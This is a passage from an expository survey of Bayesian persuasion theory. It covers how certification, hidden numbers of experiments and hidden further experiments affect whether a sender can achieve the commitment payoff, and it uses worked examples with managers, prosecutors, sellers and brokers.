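Secrecy can therefore help the receiver by drawing out evidence that the sender would have preferred not to collect. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study a sender who pays for evidence and its certification, and whose payoff rises in proportion to the receiver's estimate. His investigation can't raise her estimate on average, so if she can see him choose, he spends nothing and learns nothing useful. If she can't see his choice, and the costs of evidence and certification are low enough, he gives in to the temptation to investigate. In their model, the receiver never does worse when his choice is hidden, and does strictly better whenever hiding it leads him to investigate.

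That conclusion doesn't apply to the manager with the 50 percent certificate, whose chief executive was better off seeing the experiment. Unlike Whitmeyer and Zhang's sender, the manager can't have his exact estimate certified, and secrecy led him to replace strong evidence with weak evidence.

### Which proofs restore the commitment payoff

When the sender can prove news better than the prior, Escudé identifies exactly which changes in the available messages never hurt the sender, whatever the prior and whatever the sender's payoff from each belief. These are the changes after which every posterior that was the minimum of some message is still the minimum of some message.

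Adding a certificate, a finer scale of grades or a right to stay silent always passes this test. Replacing one certificate with another does not always pass. If the auditor raised the bar from 50 to 90 percent, the manager in the first example would gain, because 90 percent evidence gets him rollouts. But if a manager gets 1 whenever the chief executive thinks success at least as likely as failure, and nothing otherwise, his payoff would fall from 0.5 to about 0.28.

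Since the set $M(s)$ limits what the sender can say after each result, Escudé interprets it as partial commitment, and the list of minimums as a measure of how much commitment the sender has. The list is complete when, for every posterior, there is a message that the sender could not send at any lower one. This is the exact condition under which he earns the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, for every prior and every payoff that never falls as the receiver's belief rises. He only needs to be able to prove that his posterior is "at least $s$", for every $s$, rather than its exact value. For one particular problem, he needs even less, since the manager required only the certificate at 80 percent.

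The prosecutor's case shows what the proof has to contain. If he orders his test in secret, a bare "flagged" result won't persuade the judge, because he could have chosen a test that flags everybody. Suppose an independent expert examines his evidence and will certify that it puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or more. A test that flags everybody leaves that probability at 0.3, so the expert would not certify its results. The prosecutor's best choice is again the test that flags three in seven innocent defendants, and he again wins sixty convictions in a hundred cases. The judge no longer needs to know which test he ordered, because she would have used that knowledge only to work out whether the probability of guilt was at least 0.5, which the certificate already tells her.

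The outcome changes if the expert applies some other threshold:

| Lowest probability of guilt the expert certifies | Convictions | Innocent defendants convicted | Just verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 30% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.4, the prosecutor wins no convictions. Even if his evidence justified a probability of 0.5, he could prove only 0.4, and the judge would acquit. With a threshold above 0.5, each certificate requires stronger evidence than the judge does, so the prosecutor gets fewer certificates.

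### What serves the receiver best

The last row of the table is an instance of a general result. Escudé proves that the sender reveals the state in every equilibrium, whatever the prior and his payoff, exactly when 0 and 1 are the only posteriors that are the minimum of some message. This condition means that the sender can prove that the state is certainly 1, but nothing weaker. The result excludes the case in which the sender already gets his highest payoff at the prior and so has nothing to gain. A receiver who values information can't do better than learning the state.

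Under such a rule, a finding helps the sender only if it makes him certain that the state is 1. To get such findings as often as possible, he has to identify every case in which the state is 1, so he also knows that the state is 0 in all the others. If he could also prove some intermediate posterior, then for some payoffs he would aim for that posterior and reveal less.

The judge couldn't commit to a stricter standard of proof, but here she gets the same benefit without that commitment. If no expert will certify a 60 percent chance of guilt, she never sees a file that shows one. The sender doesn't necessarily lose either. The manager earns 0.75 when he can prove only certainty and 0.5 when he can prove only that the odds are at least even, so both he and the chief executive would prefer the stricter auditor.

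### Watching frequencies and punishing false claims

When the manager weakens his test, the share of projects with certificates rises from 31 to 50 percent, and a chief executive who saw all 400 reports would notice. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) models this kind of check. The sender can reassign messages however he likes, without proving anything, as long as the overall frequency of each message stays the same. A sender with transparent motives gains nothing from tampering, because his payoff depends only on how often he sends each message, so any policy he announces is credible, including the one that earns the commitment payoff.

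The check can fail when the sender also cares about the state. Lin and Liu give the example of a used-car dealer with thirty good cars in every hundred. He promises to pass all the good cars and thirty of the bad ones. If an unsold good car is worth more to him than an unsold bad one, he can fail all thirty good cars and pass sixty bad ones instead. Buyers still see sixty passes, but because they can foresee this switch, no car sells.

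Penalties for false claims can also take the place of proof. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) models an online platform whose customers can't see its algorithm. The platform announces a probability and incurs a penalty that grows with the gap between that probability and the true frequency. Without a penalty, its announcements are cheap talk. With a high enough penalty, it can earn the commitment payoff in equilibrium. When the penalty is low, the platform makes more extreme claims than it would under commitment and customers follow its recommendations only some of the time, both of which make a false recommendation less tempting.

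Guo and Shmaya also checked a real label. The property site Redfin defines a "hot home" as one with at least a 70 percent chance of an accepted offer within two weeks of its debut. They tracked 2,150 homes with this label in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, and found that 53.1 percent had an accepted offer within two weeks. Either a secretly weakened label or an honest forecasting error could produce this gap.

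### Where the argument stops

The skepticism result relies on two states and a sender who never prefers a lower belief. Under these conditions, weakening a message can't make good news rarer, but it might with more states or with a sender who sometimes wants the receiver to be less convinced. The lesson about proof has wider support. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) allows any finite number of states and lets a sender with transparent motives show an experiment together with its result. If the receiver knows how many experiments the sender can run, even if it is only one, the sender earns the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

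The sender's free choice of experiment can also hurt him. Suppose the manager had only two tests, the one that leads to posteriors of 0 and 0.8 and a perfectly accurate one. He couldn't weaken his evidence to 0.5, so the chief executive could take the 50 percent certificate to mean 0.8, and the manager would earn 0.9375. But if every available test sometimes produced nothing to show, the chief executive could no longer conclude from silence that the news was bad. And if no test could reach certainty, an auditor who certified only certainty would leave the chief executive with no evidence.

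Finally, the auditor's certificate describes the manager's posterior, which reflects everything he knows, while a laboratory report proves only what one test found. The two are equivalent when he can run only one test, but a genuine report of 0.8 is weaker evidence if he may have run a second test and hidden a failure.

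## When the number of experiments is hidden and the commitment outcome survives

A drug company that shows a regulator one successful trial may have run two others that failed. The regulator can check that trial but doesn't know how many the company had the patients, money and time to run. Arieli and Stewart use this case to motivate a model in which the sender investigates in private, as often as circumstances allow, and shows only the results he chooses. They prove that under fairly general conditions he can still earn the commitment payoff.

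### Showing the best of several results

The sender's capacity is the number of experiments he can run. It is random and at least one. Only he learns it, though both parties know the probability of each number. He then chooses that many experiments, each of any design, sees all the results and shows the receiver any subset of them. Each result he shows comes with a description of its experiment, so she can tell what it would mean on its own. She learns nothing about the experiments he leaves out. Given the state, the results are independent, so a bad product that fails a test once may still pass the next time.

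Arieli and Stewart illustrate the model with a buyer who decides whether to adopt a new product, which is equally likely to be good or bad. She gets 1 from adopting a good product, −3 from adopting a bad one, and 0 from declining. If she thinks the product is good with probability $\mu$, her expected payoff from adopting is $\mu - 3(1-\mu)$, so she adopts when $\mu$ is at least 3/4. The seller gets 1 if she adopts and 0 otherwise.

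With commitment, the seller's best test leads to a posterior of either 0 or 3/4. These must average 1/2, so the higher one occurs two thirds of the time. The test passes every good product and one in three bad ones.

Now let the capacity be $k$ with probability $r(1-r)^{k-1}$, and take $r = 1/2$. Half of the sellers can run one experiment, a quarter two, an eighth three, and so on. If they all repeated the commitment test and showed a pass whenever they got one, half of the bad products would have a pass to show. A product with a pass would then be good with probability only 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3, so the buyer would decline.

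The seller therefore needs a stricter test. Suppose it still passes every good product but passes a bad one with probability $x$. A bad product fails all $k$ attempts with probability $(1-x)^k$. Averaged over the possible capacities, the chance that a seller with a bad product has no pass to show is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} r(1-r)^{k-1}(1-x)^k \;=\; \frac{r(1-x)}{1-(1-r)(1-x)}.$$

Under commitment, buyers turn down two thirds of the bad products, so we set this expression equal to 2/3. The solution is $x = r/(r+2)$, which is 0.2 when $r$ is 1/2.

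If the buyer took a pass on this test at face value, she would believe that the product is good with probability 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 0.83. But she knows that the seller may have tried several times. All good products and a third of bad ones end up with a pass to show, so she lowers the probability to 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75, which is just enough for her to adopt. She adopts all the good products, which are half of the total, and a third of the bad ones, which are another sixth. The adoption rate is two thirds, as under commitment.

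| Seller's capacity | Share of sellers | Bad products with a pass to show | Buyer's belief after a pass, if she knew the capacity | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 20% | 0.83 | 60% |
| 2 | 25% | 36% | 0.74 | 68% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 49% | 0.67 | 74% |
| 4 or more | 12.5% | 66% | 0.60 | 83% |
| All sellers | 100% | 33% | 0.75 | 67% |

If the buyer knew that a seller could run two or more experiments, she would not adopt after seeing one pass from this test. She adopts because she can't tell him apart from the sellers who could run only one. Sellers with one experiment do worse than the commitment payoff and the others do better, and the two effects cancel out.

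The test has to be stricter when the buyer expects more attempts. If $r$ were 0.1, sellers could run ten experiments on average. The test would pass fewer than 5 percent of bad products, and a pass taken at face value would imply a 0.95 probability that the product is good. The buyer would still discount this to 0.75 and adopt two thirds of the time. She doesn't benefit from the stricter test, because the repeated attempts offset all of the added accuracy. As under commitment, adopting at a belief of 3/4 gives her no gain.

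This cancellation depends on the seller designing the test. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) showed in *Strategic sample selection* that when the distribution of the data is given, seeing only the highest results can be better or worse for the receiver than seeing the same amount of random data.

It also depends on the buyer discounting by the right amount. If she believed that $r$ was 1/2 when it was 1/4, half of the bad products would have a pass to show, and she would lose an average of 0.25 per product by adopting after every pass. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) find that receivers in the laboratory do discount selected evidence, but too little.

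### The punishing action

The manager with a 50 percent certificate was tempted to weaken his test because the certificate didn't show which test he had run. Here each result comes with a description of its experiment. The buyer adopts if she sees a pass from the test she expects and declines otherwise, even if she sees a pass from a laxer test. The seller can't gain by running a different test, so he runs the expected one as often as he can.

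Declining serves here as what Arieli and Stewart call a punishing action. It must meet two requirements. The receiver must be willing to take it at some belief, and in every state the sender must like it no better than any of the actions that occur in the commitment outcome. The punishing action may also be a random mixture of actions. Arieli and Stewart's Theorem 1 states that if the receiver has a punishing action, some equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff. (They assume for simplicity that only one commitment outcome exists.)

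A sender with transparent motives always faces such an action, because he ranks the receiver's actions the same way in every state. The action he likes least among those in the commitment outcome qualifies. The product example then generalizes. The sender uses a test with one result for each action in the commitment outcome, repeats it as often as he can, and shows the result that leads to the action he likes best.

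Arieli and Stewart give a formula for this test. Let $\nu_k$ be the probability of capacity $k$, and define

$$G(t) = \sum_{k} \nu_k\, t^k.$$

If a single attempt gives a result ranked $j$ or lower with probability $t$, then the best of the sender's attempts is ranked $j$ or lower with probability $G(t)$. Suppose the commitment outcome requires the best result to be ranked $j$ or lower with probability $C_j(\omega)$ in state $\omega$. Each attempt should then give a result ranked $j$ or lower with probability $G^{-1}(C_j(\omega))$. This is always possible because $G$ rises continuously from 0 to 1.

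In the product example, $G(0.8) = 2/3$, so a bad product should fail each attempt with probability 0.8. If every seller could run exactly three experiments, $G(t)$ would be $t^3$, and a bad product should pass each attempt with probability of about 12.6 percent. The formula can also allow for a capacity that depends on the state, with a separate $G$ for each state.

The theorem is weaker than the result for public experiments, under which the sender earns the commitment payoff in every equilibrium. In the product example, there is also an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all evidence and never adopts, so the seller shows nothing and earns 0. In that equilibrium, she would decline even if he proved that the product is good. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows this because it places no restriction on her beliefs after unexpected evidence. Dai and colleagues dispute that choice, and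 Arieli and Stewart restrict those beliefs in a refined version of the result. The equilibrium with a two-thirds adoption rate doesn't depend on the buyer rejecting proof, since proving that the product is good would win the seller only the adoption he gets anyway.

Arieli and Stewart's theorem also holds if the sender runs his experiments one at a time and sees each result before choosing the next. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian persuasion with private experimentation*, also let the sender adapt each experiment to earlier results, but they found that private experimentation makes persuasion less likely than public experimentation and leaves the receiver better informed. Adapting experiments to earlier results therefore can't by itself explain why persuasion becomes less likely.

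### When the sender's wishes depend on the state

Without transparent motives, the sender may want to show different results depending on what he has learned. Arieli and Stewart give an extreme example, recast here with a broker who profits from his client's mistakes. A price is equally likely to rise or fall. The client bets on a rise if she thinks its probability is at least 2/3, bets on a fall if she thinks that probability is at most 1/3, and otherwise stays out. The broker earns 1.5 if she bets the wrong way and nothing otherwise.

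The broker and the client would never agree on a bet if they held the same belief. But with commitment, the broker can run a test that is right two thirds of the time. The client follows it, and the broker earns 0.5 on average. If the client stays out, the broker earns nothing in either state, so staying out is a punishing action and Theorem 1 applies.

Suppose the client knows that the broker can run exactly three experiments. If he repeats a test and the results disagree, he shows her the odd one out, because it is probably wrong. The test then has to be right about 85 percent of the time. He shows a wrong result if all three are wrong or exactly one is, which happens with probability 1/3. The result she sees is again correct with probability 2/3, and he again earns 0.5.

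We can't always find the right test so directly. The sender may also want to learn the state from one of his experiments, hide that result, and use it to decide which other results to show. Arieli and Stewart therefore prove the general theorem with a fixed-point argument.

The argument starts with any test that has one result for each action in the commitment outcome. If the receiver responds to each result with the corresponding action and to anything else with the punishing action, the sender faces a decision problem. He can use all his experiments on copies of the test, or, if he has more than one, use one to learn the state and the rest on copies. He then shows the result he likes best. He needs no other options, because an experiment he doesn't intend to show is useful only for what he learns from it, and no experiment is more informative than one that reveals the state.

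His best choices determine how often each action occurs in each state. If an action occurs more often in some state than the commitment outcome requires, we make its result slightly rarer in that state. If it occurs less often, we make its result slightly more common. Write $Q$ for the test's probabilities of each result in each state, $Q'$ for the frequencies of the actions that follow from the sender's best choices, and $Q^*$ for the frequencies under commitment. The adjusted test is

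$$Q + \alpha\,(Q^* - Q'),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number small enough that the new entries are still valid probabilities. When the sender is indifferent between several choices, $Q'$ can take several values, and the argument allows for all of them and for mixtures. A standard result called Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that some test needs no adjustment. For that test, $Q'$ equals $Q^*$, so each action occurs exactly as often in each state as under commitment. By Bayes' rule the receiver's beliefs are also the same as under commitment, and her responses are therefore optimal. The proof establishes that a suitable test exists, but it doesn't provide a formula for one.

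### A result that points the wrong way

The test in such an equilibrium can look very different from the commitment test. In another of Arieli and Stewart's examples, which we can again set in a market, an adviser wants his client to make a small trade in the right direction. She has four options, and her choice depends on how likely she thinks a rise is:

- She sells heavily if the probability is below 1/3.
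- She sells a little if it is between 1/3 and 1/2.
- She buys a little if it is between 1/2 and 2/3.
- She buys heavily if it is above 2/3.

The adviser gains 0.5 from a small trade in the right direction and loses 0.5 from a small trade in the wrong direction or from any heavy trade. A rise and a fall are equally likely, and everyone knows the adviser can run exactly three experiments. With commitment, he would use a test that is right two thirds of the time, the most accurate one that doesn't lead the client to trade heavily.

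He might try running three copies of a weaker test, each right with probability 0.613, and showing the client the majority result, which is right two thirds of the time, as required. But he can do better by using one experiment to learn the state and running two copies of the test. He then has at least one correct result to show about 85 percent of the time. The client would foresee this, take the result to be right with probability 0.85, and trade heavily, which he wants to avoid.

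The solution is a test that is wrong more often than right, with an error probability of $1/\sqrt{3}$ (about 0.577). The adviser learns the state with one experiment, runs the test twice, and shows a correct result if he has one. Both runs are wrong with probability $(1/\sqrt{3})^2 = 1/3$, so he shows a correct result two thirds of the time. When the client sees the result "rise", she therefore believes that a rise has probability 2/3 and buys a little. On its own, that result would have lowered her probability of a rise from 0.5 to 0.42.

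She is right to buy because she learns more from the adviser's choice of which result to show than from the result itself. He usually has both a "rise" and a "fall", or two results of the same kind, and he shows the correct one whenever he can. He also has no reason to forgo learning the state, because if he instead ran the unreliable test three times and showed the minority result when the results disagreed, he would be right only about half the time.

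### Without a punishing action

The commitment outcome can be out of reach if the receiver has no punishing action. Consider a seller who, like the used-car dealer, would rather keep a good product than sell it. Keeping a product is worth 1 to him whatever its quality, selling a good one is worth 0.7, and selling a bad one is worth 1.7. The product is equally likely to be good or bad, and the buyer buys if she thinks it is good with probability at least 2/3. (The payoffs are those of an example by Arieli and Stewart, with a round number for its one free parameter.)

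Neither of the buyer's actions can serve as a punishment, because the seller prefers no sale when the product is good and a sale when it is bad. Mixing the two actions doesn't help. With commitment, the seller would sell all the good products and half of the bad ones, which gives posteriors of 2/3 and 0 and an average payoff of 1.025.

Suppose that the seller can run either one experiment or two, with equal probability, and that some equilibrium produces the commitment outcome. The buyer then declines only when the product is certainly bad. A seller who knows that his product is bad still wants to sell it, so he would stay silent if silence ever led to a sale. Silence must therefore lead to no sale, and any seller can guarantee himself a payoff of 1 by saying nothing.

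A seller with two experiments can exploit that guarantee by copying whatever a seller with one experiment does and using his other experiment to learn the quality. If the product is bad, he keeps copying. If it is good, he says nothing and gets 1 instead of the 0.7 he would have got from selling it. Half of the products are good, so this raises his average payoff by 0.15. A seller with one experiment earns at least 1, so the average over both kinds of seller is at least 1.075. But no equilibrium can give more than the commitment payoff of 1.025, so no equilibrium has the commitment outcome.

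### When some senders cannot run any experiment

So far every sender has been able to run at least one experiment. Let $\nu_0$ be the probability that he can't run any, and assume transparent motives and a single action that he likes least among those in the commitment outcome. Theorem 2 states that he can earn the commitment payoff in some equilibrium exactly when

$$\nu_0 \;\le\; \min_{\omega} P(a_1 \mid \omega),$$

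where $a_1$ is that least-liked action and $P(a_1 \mid \omega)$ is how often it occurs in state $\omega$ under commitment.

A sender with no experiments has to stay silent. If silence led to anything better than $a_1$, senders with poor results would also stay silent, so silence must lead to $a_1$. Since the sender has no experiments with probability $\nu_0$ in every state, $a_1$ must occur with at least that probability in every state. If the commitment outcome meets this condition, senders who can experiment can choose a test that produces the remaining probability of each action.

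In the product-adoption example, the seller's least-preferred action is for the buyer to decline, and under commitment the buyer never declines a good product. The minimum is therefore 0, so $\nu_0$ has to be 0 as well. Suppose one seller in a hundred can't run a test. Then one good product in a hundred goes unsold, and to keep the buyer's belief at 3/4 after a pass, the other sellers can sell only a third as many bad products as good ones. The adoption rate is at most 0.99 × 2/3, or 66 percent, which is less than one percentage point below the commitment payoff.

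$\nu_0$ can be higher when the bad news in the commitment outcome is not conclusive. Suppose a chief executive pays for a pilot if she thinks a project is sound with probability at least 1/4, and for a full rollout if the probability is at least 3/4. The manager gets 2 from a pilot and 3 from a full rollout, and the prior is 1/2. His best test leads to posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability, for an average payoff of 2.5. Under this test, a quarter of the sound projects and three quarters of the unsound ones get only a pilot, so $\nu_0$ can be as high as 1/4.

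At that limit, the managers who can run a test pass every sound project and a third of the unsound ones, so a project that passes is sound with probability 3/4. The silent cases are the unsound projects that failed and the quarter of all projects that no one could test. A project in this combined group is sound with probability exactly 1/4. The chief executive pays for a pilot in every silent case, and the manager earns 2.5.

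The theorem also covers senders whose preferences depend on the state, provided that one action in the commitment outcome is worse for them than any other in every state. The broker doesn't meet this condition, and any chance that he can't run an experiment rules out the commitment outcome. The client would then sometimes face silence and have to respond with one of her two bets, say on a fall. Whenever the broker thought a rise more likely than a fall, he would stay silent to get her to bet the wrong way. He would show evidence for a rise only when he thought a rise no more likely than a fall, so she could not believe in a rise with probability 2/3 after seeing it.

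## When hidden further experiments defeat the commitment outcome

A drug company must register the trials it runs to win approval, but it can keep studying the drug after it goes on sale, and doctors may not hear promptly about a study that goes badly. Merck, for example, delayed releasing data from post-approval trials that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Dai and colleagues model a sender in this position and find that he sometimes falls short of the commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even though Arieli and Stewart prove that a sender can reach it when the number of experiments is hidden.

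### One public experiment, then private ones

The sender has transparent motives. He first runs an experiment in public, and the receiver sees its design and result. He then privately learns his capacity, which in this model is the number of further experiments he can run and may be zero. He runs them one at a time, choosing each in light of the earlier results, and shows whichever results he likes, as in Arieli and Stewart's model.

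The sender still earns his commitment payoff if the receiver knows how many further experiments he can run. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor can order exactly three more tests. He runs his best test in public, then runs three tests that are as uninformative as coin flips and shows her all three results. She now knows that he is hiding nothing, so she relies on the public result alone. He can do this no matter how she would have interpreted silence, so he earns the commitment payoff in every equilibrium.

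This no longer works when the receiver doesn't know the sender's capacity to run further experiments. A sender who can't run any has no way to prove that, because his silence looks the same as the silence of a sender who ran one and hid the result.

### Credible beliefs

Her suspicion only matters if the sender has something to gain by investigating further. Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if he would not gain by proving any state that the belief leaves possible. If $\hat v(\mu)$ is his payoff when the receiver holds belief $\mu$, and $\hat v(\omega)$ is his payoff when she is certain of state $\omega$, then $\mu$ is credible when

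$$\hat v(\mu) \ge \hat v(\omega) \quad \text{for every } \omega \text{ with } \mu(\omega) > 0.$$

The prosecutor's best test leads the judge to a belief of either 0 or 0.5. Both beliefs are credible because further proof could not help the prosecutor after either result. He can therefore order the test in public and stop, and the judge has no reason to think he kept investigating.

A manager who has won a pilot may be able to win a full rollout by proving that his project is sound. He can privately run a perfectly accurate test, show the result if the project is sound, and otherwise say nothing and keep the pilot. Because he has this option, the belief that won him the pilot is not credible.

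Hidden further experiments can't defeat the commitment outcome when the receiver has only two actions, such as approving a drug or rejecting it. A belief that leads to approval already gives the sender his best outcome. If a belief that leads to rejection left open some state that would win approval if proved, the sender could have won more approvals with an experiment that identified that state, so his original experiment would not have been his best. Titova and Zhang likewise find that with two actions there is always a commitment outcome that gives an informed sender at least as much as proving the state would. Hidden further experiments therefore matter mainly for graded decisions, such as how much to invest or how widely to prescribe.

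### What the manager loses

Dai and colleagues solve one example exactly, which we can set in the manager's company. The prior probability that a project is sound is 0.1. The chief executive pays for a pilot if she thinks the probability that the project is sound is at least 0.25, and for a rollout if she thinks it is at least 0.75. A pilot is worth 1 to the manager and a rollout is worth 2. He runs one test in public and then has an even chance of being able to run one more in private.

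With commitment, his test would lead to a belief of 0 or 0.25, for a payoff of 0.1/0.25 = 0.4. Suppose there are 1,200 projects and 120 are sound. The test would pass all the sound projects and 360 unsound ones, and all 480 would get a pilot. Under full disclosure, only the 120 sound projects would get rollouts, for a payoff of 2 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Suppose the manager runs the commitment test in public, and the chief executive pays for a pilot whenever a project passes and he shows her nothing more. Half of the managers, with 240 of the passing projects, can run a second test, and they hide any failures. A perfectly accurate second test would win rollouts for their 60 sound projects and leave the rest with pilots. They can do slightly better with a test that passes those 60 and also 20 unsound projects, since a project that passes is then sound with probability exactly 0.75, which is enough for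 a rollout.

With the second of these tests, the chief executive hears nothing more about 400 projects. The manager had no second test for 240 of them, and the other 160 failed one. Only 60 of the 400, or 15 percent, are sound, so the chief executive refuses to pay for pilots and the commitment outcome no longer occurs.

The manager's best response is to make the public test stricter. If it passes the 120 sound projects and only 200 unsound ones, a project that passes has a 0.375 probability of being sound. Managers with a second test again win 80 rollouts, and they hide 80 failures. The chief executive now hears nothing more about the other 240 projects. Of these, 60 are sound, which is exactly 25 percent, so she pays for pilots. The manager's average payoff is (240 × 1 + 80 × 2)/1,200, or about 0.33.

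The table gives the most he can earn from each public test, with the commitment payoff in the first row for comparison.

| Public test | What follows a pass | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A pass means 0.25, and he can commit | Pilot | 0.40 |
| A pass means 0.375 | Pilot, or a rollout after a second pass | 0.33 |
| A pass means 0.25 | Pilot if he shows an uninformative second test, and half the time if he shows nothing | 0.30 |
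| A pass means 0.75 | Rollout | 0.27 |
| Fully accurate | Rollout | 0.20 |

In the third row, the chief executive funds silent managers only half the time. This is just enough to make a manager who has a second test run an uninformative one, which proves that he is hiding nothing. Managers who have no second test are worse off, because they can only stay silent and so are funded half the time.

The chief executive gains from the manager's lack of commitment. With commitment, she gets no benefit from funding his projects. In his best equilibrium without it, 80 projects reach a probability of 0.75, at which funding them makes her strictly better off.

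The general formula shows how the loss depends on the odds. Let $\nu_0$ be the probability that the manager has no second test, $a$ and $b$ the thresholds for a pilot and a rollout, and $H$ the value of a rollout when a pilot is worth 1. If the prior $\mu_0$ is below $a$ and $H/b$ is less than $1/a$, his highest equilibrium payoff is

$$\mu_0 \max\left\{\frac{1}{a} - \frac{\nu_0 (H-1)}{b-a},\;\; \frac{\nu_0}{a} + \frac{(1-\nu_0)H}{b}\right\}.$$

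With the numbers above, this equals 0.4 when $\nu_0$ is 0 or 1, since the chief executive then knows his capacity. It is lowest, at 0.32, when $\nu_0$ is 0.4.

Dai and colleagues point out that the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole difference between the commitment payoff and the full-disclosure payoff. By the same formula, this happens only when the two payoffs are nearly equal. In this family of examples, the loss is always less than a quarter of the commitment payoff.

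### How much uncertainty it takes

Dai and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers what they call monotone environments. In these, one can rank the states and the actions so that the sender always prefers a higher action, and the receiver gains more from a higher action when the state is higher. The theorem has two parts:

- If every belief in the commitment outcome is credible, then some equilibrium gives the sender the commitment payoff, whatever the probabilities of the different capacities.
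- If at least one of those beliefs is not credible, then for some probabilities every equilibrium leaves him short of the commitment payoff by at least a fixed amount. Examples include equal odds on every capacity from zero up to some sufficiently large number, and any probabilities close to these.

In the first part's equilibrium, the sender runs his best experiment in public and then stops. If he shows anything more, the receiver assumes the state that is worst for the sender among those the evidence allows, unless he has shown as many results as any sender could have. Because these beliefs are credible, the sender can't gain by showing more.

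The second part rests on a deviation available to any sender with a spare experiment. He copies a sender whose capacity is one lower. Whenever this leads to a belief that is not credible, he uses the spare experiment to learn the state and shows the result only if it helps him. Let $V_t$ be the equilibrium payoff of a sender with capacity $t$, and let $\omega$ be a state he would like to prove. If $q_t$ is the probability, in state $\omega$, that a sender with capacity $t$ ends at such a belief, and $g$ is the gain from proving $\omega$ there, then

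$$V_{t+1} - V_t \ge \mu_0(\omega)\, q_t\, g.$$

Each extra experiment must therefore raise the sender's payoff, but it can't exceed what he gets when the receiver takes the action that is best for the sender. If many capacities are reasonably likely, $q_t$ must be small for most of them. The receiver then rarely holds the belief required for the commitment outcome.

With only a few capacities, the sender's payoff can rise, and the commitment outcome can survive even if its beliefs are not credible. In another of Dai and colleagues' examples, the sender gets 2, 3 or 3.5 when the receiver's belief reaches 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and nothing below 1/4. The prior is 3/8, and the commitment outcome leads to beliefs of 1/4 and 1/2 equally often, for an average payoff of 2.5. Neither belief is credible, because proof of the good state would earn the sender 3.5.

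The public experiment is uninformative. One sender in three has no further experiment. The others can run one privately, and they choose a test that always passes in the good state and passes with probability 3/5 in the bad state. They show only passes. The receiver believes the state is good with probability 1/2 after a pass and 1/4 after silence, exactly as under commitment. Senders with a test earn 2.75 on average, and those without one earn 2. A sender with a test could instead choose one that passes only in the good state, but he would earn only about 2.56 because he would lose the passes he now gets in the bad state.

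In this example, the sender can't earn exactly the commitment payoff in any equilibrium if seven or more capacities are possible. In the commitment outcome, no sender gets more than 3 in the good state, so a sender with a spare experiment could gain at least 0.5 in that state by proving that the state is good. The good state has probability 3/8, so each step up in capacity must raise the sender's average payoff by at least 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875. But every sender's average payoff in the commitment outcome lies between 2 and 3, so there can be at most five steps, and therefore at most six capacities.

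The sender can still get almost the commitment payoff in some equilibrium if the receiver is almost certain of the sender's capacity, whatever that capacity is (Theorem 3). When every sender can run at least one further experiment, the construction extends the coin-flip idea. A sender with the likely capacity runs nearly the best experiment and fills his other slots with uninformative ones, while the rare senders with less capacity reveal the state.

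Theorem 2 drops the ranking of states and actions but requires more than a single belief that isn't credible. There must be a state in which proof earns the sender more than anything he gets in that state under commitment. Beyond that, the theorem requires only that sufficiently many capacities each have more than a negligible probability. The manager with a prior of 0.1 meets the requirement about proof, because a sound project never gets more than a pilot in his commitment outcome, while proof would win it a rollout. If his prior were 0.5, his best test would lead to beliefs of 0.25 and 0.75. Some sound projects would then get a rollout without proof, and proof could win them nothing more, so only Theorem 1 would apply.

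In an earlier version of the paper, Dai and colleagues show that the same conclusions hold if the sender knows his capacity before he chooses the public experiment, and if each further experiment has a small cost.

### Showing results in order

A sender can hide results even under a rule against cherry-picking. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, considers a sender who can show a result only if he also shows every earlier one. For instance, a professor who reports that a second journal accepted his paper must also report that the first one rejected it. But the sender can stop reporting at any point and leave out all later results.

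In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise from his dean. His research is good with probability 1/5. The dean gives a small raise if she thinks this probability is at least 2/5 and a big one if she thinks it is at least 4/5. The small raise is worth 1 to him and the big one is worth 6/5. He can run as many experiments as he likes, and she sees only those he shows her.

If his experiments were public, he would choose one that always passes good research and passes bad research with probability 3/8. He would pass with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 3/8 = 1/2 and earn 0.5. In private, he could follow a pass with a perfectly accurate experiment. If it showed the research was good, he would report both results and get the big raise. If it didn't, he would report only the first pass, as the rule allows, and expect the small raise. The dean foresees this and discounts a first pass reported alone.

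Lou proves that an equilibrium can contain only beliefs at which the sender has no reason to learn more in secret. With two states, these are exactly the credible beliefs, which here are 0 and everything from 4/5 upward. The sender's best payoff is again the height of a concave envelope at the prior, but one drawn over those beliefs alone. The professor achieves it with an experiment that passes bad research with probability only 1/16. He gets the big raise with probability 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/16 = 1/4 and earns 0.3. (Lou gives the probability of the big raise as 40 percent, but the experiment described produces it in 25 percent of cases.)

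Full disclosure would earn the professor 0.24, so he keeps little of what commitment would have added. Restricting the manager to credible beliefs in the same way would give him 0.27, the payoff from aiming directly for rollouts. The manager can earn 0.33 because half of the managers have no second test, so the chief executive can still pay for a pilot when a manager shows her nothing more. The dean, by contrast, knows that the professor could always have looked further.

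The ordering rule fails because the professor runs the risky experiment last. The rule would stop him from disclosing a later success while hiding an earlier failure, but the deviation that undermines the commitment outcome only requires him to hide the final result.

### Whether the receiver must believe unexpected proof

Arieli and Stewart's theorem covers every sender with transparent motives, including those whose commitment outcome contains beliefs that are not credible. This conflicts with the negative results of Dai and colleagues, and the main difference is in what the receiver may believe when the sender shows her something she did not expect. The public first experiment doesn't explain the conflict, because the negative results also hold without one, provided that the sender can always run a private experiment.

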